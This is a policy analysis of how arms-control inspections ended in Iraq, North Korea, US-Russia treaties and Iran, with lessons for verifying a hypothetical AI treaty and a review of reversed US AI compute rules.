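If B's new leaders deleted a secret model with no outsiders present, they might later be unable to prove that it was gone. Iraq destroyed chemical weapons this way in 1991 and could not prove it afterward, and its inspections ended in a war over weapons it no longer had.

### Iraq

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, and on 3 April the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 km, and sanctions on its oil would stay until it did. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

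Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections from the start. In June 1991, guards fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks that were carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a military site. That summer, Iraqi officials also secretly destroyed many of their undeclared weapons and kept few records of it. After they admitted this in 1992, inspectors could dig up fragments but couldn't establish how many weapons there had been.

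UNSCOM still oversaw the destruction of about 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Some of its best detective work relied on foreign sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals needed, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm.

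UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq broke down in less than seven weeks in late 1998. Iraq stopped all cooperation on 31 October, then agreed to resume it on 14 November, when American and British forces were about to attack. On 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still withholding documents and obstructing visits, though he did not claim to have found new weapons. The UN withdrew the inspectors the next day on American advice, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing that night. Saddam then refused to let the inspectors return, but he had not expelled them, as people often say.

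Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. B could similarly claim that a network tap was being used for spying, and the claim might be true.

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under a new UN body headed by Hans Blix. They made more than 700 visits in less than four months. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile that had flown up to 183 km in tests, and Iraq began destroying the missiles when Blix told it to. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Blix said he needed a few more months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

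American intelligence had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team that searched the country after the invasion, found no such stockpile. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. (Soldiers did come across thousands of old chemical shells, which Iraq had made before 1991.)

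The inspections in Iraq had largely worked, but after four years without them, few people in Washington believed it. After a similar gap, A can plan its defence cautiously by assuming the worst, that B has a secret model. This becomes dangerous when officials forget that the model is only an assumption.

### North Korea

Within months of its first inspections in North Korea, the IAEA found that the country's 1992 declaration didn't match the agency's own analysis of its plutonium and nuclear waste, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The difference suggested hidden plutonium. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended that decision in June. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that stopped inspectors from working out how it had used the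 reactor.

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founding leader, died that July, as talks with the United States were beginning. His son, Kim Jong Il, continued them, and in October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze the Yongbyon reactor, two larger reactors it was building, and the plants that made fuel and extracted plutonium. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material and supply fuel oil until the first one was running.

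IAEA inspectors usually worked at Yongbyon in pairs, for about two weeks at a time. They had 15 cameras running day and night and could make surprise visits within an hour, IAEA staff later recalled. Above all, they were guarding about 8,000 used fuel rods, which stayed in a pond for eight years. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, according to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). That was enough for about three bombs by the IAEA's rule of 8 kg per bomb.

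George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton in January 2001. A month later North Korea threatened to leave the framework if Bush departed from Clinton's policy (Wagner, *D.P.R.K. Threatens to End Missile Moratorium, Nuclear Cooperation*). The new administration's review that June favoured improving the framework, but in January 2002 Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

The dispute that ended the framework was over uranium enrichment, which the inspectors weren't monitoring. In October 2002 a US envoy, James Kelly, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, relying on evidence from American intelligence, not the IAEA. In his Senate testimony, *Dealing With North Korea's Nuclear Programs*, Kelly (2004) says a senior official replied that American hostility had left North Korea no choice. By the time he testified, North Korea was denying that it had an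 enrichment programme.

According to the United States, North Korea broke the deal first. The framework required North Korea to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the framework for the United States, told the Senate in December 1994 that any enrichment would be a breach. Kelly adds that North Korea had been pursuing enrichment for years, even while negotiating for better relations.

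North Korea's foreign ministry replied article by article on 25 October, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*. The ministry said the United States had promised the power reactors by 2003 but after eight years had only prepared the site. It said Washington had kept its sanctions despite promising to normalise relations, and had listed North Korea as a nuclear target despite promising not to threaten it with nuclear weapons. It also said the United States was demanding inspections earlier than the agreement required. In November the consortium suspended fuel oil deliveries. In a statement headed *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002), the ministry said the deliveries were the last promise Washington had still been keeping.

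Both accounts are partly right. The reactors were years late, with the first concrete poured only in August 2002 and key nuclear parts not due until 2005. But the delay was public, whereas the enrichment was secret. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, though this doesn't establish how far the enrichment work had got by 2002.

Monitoring in North Korea ended within a few weeks after the oil shipments stopped. The December dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which was written during the events. Most of the later dates come from the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* and North Korea's own statements.

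| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea says it will lift the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 December | North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor and disable equipment there |
| 22 December | They do the same at the pond with the 8,000 rods |
| 23–24 December | They cut seals at the fuel plant and the plutonium plant |
| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors out |
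| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT the next day |
| Mid-January | By its own account, it starts extracting plutonium from the rods |
| 27 February | The United States confirms that the reactor is running again |
| End of June | By its own account, North Korea finishes extracting the plutonium |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea carries out its first nuclear test |

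The inspectors were present when the monitoring ended, and they took home the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. They knew precisely when the monitoring had stopped and how much plutonium was involved, but they couldn't tell what happened to the plutonium next. The Arms Control Association reported that American visitors to the pond in January 2004 saw that the rods were gone but couldn't confirm that North Korea had extracted the plutonium.

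North Korea's stated intentions were not a reliable guide to what it would do. On the day it announced its withdrawal, its UN ambassador said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003).

The number of rods limited how much plutonium North Korea could extract quickly. B's chips have no such limit, because they can do more computation every day. B would also be faster: a 29-day training run started when North Korea sent its letter of 12 December would have finished on 10 January, before the withdrawal from the NPT took effect.

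North Korea let inspectors back in after a new deal, and in July 2007 they confirmed the shutdown of five facilities and sealed them. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove the seals from the plutonium plant, and in April 2009, with Kim Jong Il still in power, it ended all cooperation.

### The United States and Russia

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. To check that a Soviet factory at Votkinsk had stopped shipping the banned SS-20, thirty American inspectors lived next to it for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The Americans stayed through the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the collapse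 of the Soviet Union that December. Their staying is probably the best evidence that inspections can survive a regime change in a nuclear power, though Moscow's new leaders wanted good relations with Washington. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty.

The inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the violation that later led to the end of the treaty, because a company in another city had developed the missile. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration, relying on American intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later said that the missile's range was only 480 km. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

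Obama kept the United States in the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to comply. Donald Trump had much the same evidence, plus several more years of Russian denials, and decided to leave. He announced this in October 2018, the United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. The test used a launcher from the same family as those in Romania, and Russia said this proved its point.

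New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel.

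In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He said that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia also stopped sharing the data that the treaty required. By then nobody had carried out an inspection for almost three years, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023. B could take advantage of a similar interruption. If an epidemic or a fire gave it a good reason to postpone visits, A might find it hard to say when the postponement had become a refusal, unless the treaty set a date for visits to resume.

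Without inspections, the United States was less sure what Russia was doing. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report, says Washington never accused Russia of breaking the limits. In the same report, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says American intelligence can tell whether Russia is keeping its promises. The State Department was more cautious. Its report for 2024 said it couldn't confirm Russian compliance and that Russia might at times have gone slightly over the warhead limit. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines Russia has, but not how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to check. A would have much the same trouble with the chips at B's site.

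New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. His officials wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing quickly, and China refused to take part.

Very little has replaced New START. As it expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021. *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026) reported that their negotiators also saw a need to start new talks quickly. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. But in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries still had no arms control dialogue.

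On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

### Who was in charge when the inspections ended

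| Break | Who left | Had that country's leader changed? | Notice | When someone exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | Iraq stopped cooperating, and the UN then withdrew its inspectors | No | None, though inspectors stayed in Iraq for most of the next 46 days | By 2002 for missile range; searchers found no new chemical stockpile |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | North Korea | No, but the American president had | 19 days before the inspectors left, and one day before it quit the NPT | About two weeks after the inspectors left, by its own account |
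| INF Treaty, 2019 | The United States | Yes, in 2017 | Six months | The United States 16 days after the treaty ended; Russia years before, according to Washington |
| New START, 2023 | Russia suspended its participation | Not since it extended the treaty in 2021 | None | No confirmed case before the treaty expired |
| New START, 2026 | Nobody, because the treaty expired | Both had agreed to the end date in 2021; the American president had since changed | Five years | No limit remained |

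Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and Putin each broke off inspections they had personally accepted. Saddam was in a dispute with the other side over sanctions, Kim over fuel oil and Putin over the war in Ukraine. Anyone watching only for elections and coups in these countries would have had no warning.

This is compatible with the research that links new leaders to broken alliances. Suppose a country gets a new leader in one year out of eight, and the risk of a break doubles in that year. Seven of every nine breaks would still come in ordinary years, because there are more of them. We also can't tell from a handful of famous failures how much a change of leader adds to the risk. The INF case suggests a new leader can matter a good deal, since Obama and Trump reached opposite decisions about the same suspected violation.

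Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties had the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. The parties to the INF Treaty and New START did so, as Brazil and Argentina still do. But in 2023 Putin evidently decided that Russia could do without inspecting American sites.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate for AI and automatic inspections whenever computing data look abnormal. They argue that states rarely demand a special inspection of a country with a powerful protector. Automatic inspections might reveal a secret violation sooner, but they wouldn't have helped much at Yongbyon, where the violation was open and the inspectors saw it begin. The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The council discussed it on 9 April and expressed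 "concern". By its own account, North Korea had by then been extracting plutonium for almost three months.

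## What happened to inspections in Iran between 2015 and 2026?

The Security Council had prepared a much quicker response for Iran. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, a serious breach could bring back old UN sanctions within 30 days, and no permanent member could veto their return. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but at the end of November 2026 inspectors had access to only one of Iran's nuclear sites.

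### What the deal required

Iran negotiated the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran could enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, at a single plant in Natanz. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

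American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If $F$, $P$ and $T$ are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in them, the work is

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

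The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from the permitted stockpile would have reduced the work by about 940 units. An IR-1 centrifuge produces perhaps 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year to do the rest.

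Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors watch its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra inspection work at €10.4 million a year, a small sum given that several governments were prepared to bomb the programme.

The deal's legal form was much weaker than its inspections. Barack Obama's administration told Congress that the deal was an unsigned set of political commitments. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

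The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which contained the *snapback* clause. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach by Iran, and the sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could force their return by vetoing continued relief, and none could use its veto to prevent it. Under the resolution's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), all its provisions, including snapback, were to end ten years after the deal's adoption, on 18 October 2025.

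### America leaves and Iran responds

Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He objected that it had end dates and did not cover missiles. Inspectors had found Iran within the main limits throughout, though it had twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water. Hassan Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the deal, was still Iran's president, and Ali Khamenei was still Supreme Leader.

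Iran kept to the main limits for another year while the Europeans looked for ways to offset the American sanctions. From July 2019 it broke those limits one at a time, announcing each step and offering to reverse it if the other parties restored the promised benefits.

| Term of the deal | When Iran first broke it | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About 203 kg of enriched uranium | July 2019 | 9,874.9 kg |
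| Enrichment to 3.67% | July 2019 | Up to 60% |
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching, at Natanz only | November 2019, when it restarted enrichment at Fordow | More than 20,000 centrifuges of four types at three plants |
| Additional Protocol and access to centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No access |

The uranium figures come from the IAEA's 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The centrifuge count comes from *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) by Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency.

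In August 2020, Trump tried to use the snapback clause. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States had given up that right when it left the deal, and Joe Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Biden wanted to rejoin the deal, but Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks stalled in 2022.

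Inspectors lost access during those talks. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and its parliament passed a law ordering the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions ended. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary compromise, the IAEA's cameras kept running in the workshops, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if it got sanctions relief. That September, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to extend some of this monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the IAEA's board did criticise Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras.

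Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but from 2021 they couldn't follow new centrifuges from the workshop to the plant. So four years before the bombing, the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (2026), but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and it has never seen the Isfahan plant or learned exactly where it is.

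On 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rauf explains that the law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council block inspections until certain security conditions were met. Iran argued that it was still complying with its safeguards agreement, because the council could approve visits case by case. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that no state could suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

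Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September to resume inspections. Iran would report on its bombed facilities and the uranium in them, and inspectors would follow agreed procedures at every declared site. The arrangement set no deadline for the report.

By then France, Germany and the United Kingdom had triggered snapback. They acted because Iran had not resumed full cooperation, accounted for its enriched uranium or entered direct talks with Washington, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report. The old resolutions returned on 28 September, 30 days after the European request, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That was 19 days after the Cairo signing and 20 days before the snapback clause expired, so the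 Europeans could have delayed their request by three weeks at most without risking losing their main penalty.

China and Russia opposed the restoration but could not stop it. Iran called it void and said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. After the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, Iran formally ended the arrangement. Iran had never carried out the part that dealt with the bombed sites.

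Iran allowed more inspections than its announcements implied. Inspectors kept visiting facilities that the strikes had missed, even after 20 November. By late February 2026 they had been to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the damaged facilities.

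### The war of 2026

Grossi signed off on that report on 27 February. American and Iranian negotiators had met indirectly in Geneva the day before, and technical talks were to follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months.

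Khamenei's death, after more than 36 years in power, did not lead Iran to open any sites to inspectors. The Islamic Republic survived, and Pezeshkian, who had signed the suspension law, remained president. Opening sites would have exposed a programme that Iran's surviving leaders had run themselves, in the middle of a war, whereas Syria's rebels could blame Assad for what they found.

For a few weeks a settlement looked possible. On 17 June, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would decide what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to a Persian text of the agency's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Within a week, Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the headline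 of Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such referral for Iran in 20 years and came 15 months after the board's finding of June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western sponsors said the board had repeatedly delayed this step to give Iran time to cooperate, in a joint statement the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). China and Russia voted against the referral, and neither is likely to support new penalties, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD. The referral gave Iran little new reason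 to change course because the old sanctions had already returned.

Iran let inspectors back into the Bushehr nuclear power station in September and October but nowhere else. On 3 November it wrote to the IAEA that Trump's threats to attack again made normal inspections impossible. Its mission in Vienna had already argued, in a note carried by the Iranian news agency Mehr (2026), that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In his report of 13 November, Grossi accepted that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News, but he did not accept that they released Iran from its duties.

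### Why the agency can't account for the uranium

The missing material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records.

Before the strikes, the IAEA kept track of the uranium through frequent visits, accounting reports and tags on the storage cylinders. It aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. The agency lost continuity of knowledge over this material on 13 June 2025, and its inspectors have not seen the cylinders since. As the strikes began, Iran said it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, which could mean that it had moved some of them, but it did not explain the measures. It also has not filed the special report that its safeguards agreement requires after such an event.

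The uranium is easy to move. Rauf estimates that all of it would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. In March 2026 Grossi said much of it was probably still in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance but couldn't reveal what the vehicles were carrying.

Grossi therefore can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, but he has not claimed that it has. The available evidence is consistent with the cylinders being intact in the tunnels, buried under rubble, burst open or hidden somewhere else. Iran's refusal to let anyone look is weak evidence of diversion, because a government that was secretly building a bomb would refuse, but so might one that expected to be bombed again. Iran says that information from inspections could help the United States choose targets, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA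 Meeting*, a strongly partisan Iranian report. The United States has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the reward could turn inspectors into spies, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iraq made a similar complaint in the 1990s, with some justification.

The uncertainty matters because Iran, by enriching uranium to 60%, has already done about 99% of the separative work needed to reach 90%. If it left tails enriched to 20%, it could finish one bomb's worth with about 62 more separative work units. A thousand IR-1 centrifuges could do that in 25 days. The agency lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, so it can't rule out a hidden plant of that size. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon.

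If Iran reopened the tunnels, inspectors could read the cylinders' tags, weigh them and take samples, then compare the results with records from just before the strikes, which list the quantity and enrichment level of every tagged cylinder. But if some cylinders had leaked, inspectors would have to estimate the loss by examining contaminated debris. A 10% shortfall would be about 44 kg of uranium, slightly more than the IAEA's measure for one bomb, and inspectors might never establish whether the bombing had scattered it or somebody had taken it.

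### What ended the inspections?

Supporters of the 2015 deal say that verification worked until politicians ended it, which is largely true for declared sites. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits before Trump withdrew from the deal, and afterwards they measured most of Iran's breaches as they happened. They were still regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz in November 2024. The IAEA's assessment of May 2025 found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

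The same assessment is also the best evidence against inspections, because it shows that they revealed much less about undeclared places than about Natanz. It concerned four places that Iran had never declared, three of which had belonged to an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's covert work from 2015 to 2018, while the deal was in effect. The investigation resumed after Israel stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran's answers never satisfied the inspectors, who suspected that some of the old material and equipment had gone to an unknown location.

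Critics say the deal was too weak or too short to last. Its centrifuge limits would have started to ease in January 2026 even if everyone had complied. Iran had also kept its enrichment technology, so it could go from breaking the 3.67% limit to making uranium enriched to 60% in only 21 months. The end date did damage in 2025 because it led the Europeans to use snapback just as the Cairo arrangement was starting.

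But the deal broke down in its third year, before any of the main limits had expired, and longer limits would not have kept Trump in it. Iran has also stopped carrying out most of its basic safeguards agreement, which has been in force since 1974 and lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. The critics have a better case about the deal's political form, because a new president could leave it without asking Congress, and Iran knew that the next one could do the same.

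The strikes are the most direct reason the agency lost track of the uranium. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities nearly every day. Both attacks also came at bad moments for verification. The first began on the day inspectors planned to visit the new plant. The second came just before technical talks in Vienna, after inspectors had spent six months regaining access to the undamaged sites.

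Defenders of the strikes can answer that they destroyed much of what the inspectors had been watching. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the June attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). In October 2026 Grossi said he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. This is a serious point, since Iran's known capacity to enrich is far smaller than it was. But the strikes did much more to destroy large, fixed machines than to account for small cylinders of uranium. If A bombed B's data centre, it would have a similar problem, because it could destroy the chips and still not know where the copies of the weights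 were.

The inspectors are still out because Iran won't let them in, not because of the bombing. The IAEA says that it could return at short notice and that no technical or safety problem prevents it. Its teams have worked near the front line in Ukraine, under arrangements negotiated for each mission. Iran's conditions have been getting harder to meet. In mid-November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other demands had been met. Two weeks later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the IAEA had no right to demand access unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes before inspecting nuclear sites*.

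## Have rules on AI compute already been reversed?

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and ordered companies to report large training runs in 2023, but it has since reversed several of its rules on AI chips and training. Such domestic rules provide the nearest evidence because no state has inspectors at another state's AI data centres, so there is no case yet of a state shutting them out as Iran did the IAEA's. The treaty between A and B would depend on similar domestic rules for the company that runs B's site.

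### The duty to report training runs

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights, who held them and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. B's 100,000 H100s would be almost exactly at that threshold.

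These reports covered much of what B would declare under the treaty, but the Commerce Department had to take them largely on trust. Biden demanded only reports, though the 1950 law also allowed the president to have officials inspect a company's premises.

The reporting duty took effect in early 2024. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report quarterly and to cover their plans for the next six months. The regulation was still a proposal on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. The order had lasted just under 15 months.

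The reporting duty probably ended just as companies were starting to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released the following month, took several times 10^26 operations to train. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the Commerce Department had learned from them.

### Ending a regulation by press release

Five days before Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was an *interim final rule*, which has legal force before the agency has responded to public comments. Exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

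On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. One version of the announcement said that the department had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. The second was more accurate, because an agency normally has to make a new regulation to remove an old one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found a year later that the framework was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it were gone. GAO also concluded that the announcement counted as a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it could take effect.

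The department tried to fix this by sending the White House a draft rule in February 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS finally removed the framework on 19 November 2026 as part of a new chip rule, noting that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A count of regulations in force, similar to Nyarko's count of treaties, would have recorded the framework as surviving for 22 months.

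The US government lost the licence applications and company reports that the framework would have produced. It also lost a possible warning about training runs. Companies would have had to treat certain training of controlled models as a sign that the weights might be sent to a forbidden destination, and to check whether sending them there was lawful.

Dropping the framework also cast doubt on an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the framework had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so after May 2025 companies asked BIS whether it still applied. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). If B stopped enforcing one of its record-keeping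 rules, A might similarly find companies unsure whether the others still applied.

### Selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those controls stayed in place through the change of government in January 2025. Trump's own administration made most of the later reversals.

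In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. By July they were promising to grant the licences. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, which would have forced exporters to find out who owned their customers. Six weeks later it suspended that rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

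Nvidia's H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a separate review of each application. Under the conditions in its Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the buyer has to screen out unauthorised remote users.

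A looser rule can give the US government more information than a ban, because the government learns who is buying and how much from each licensed sale. It has probably learned little this way so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

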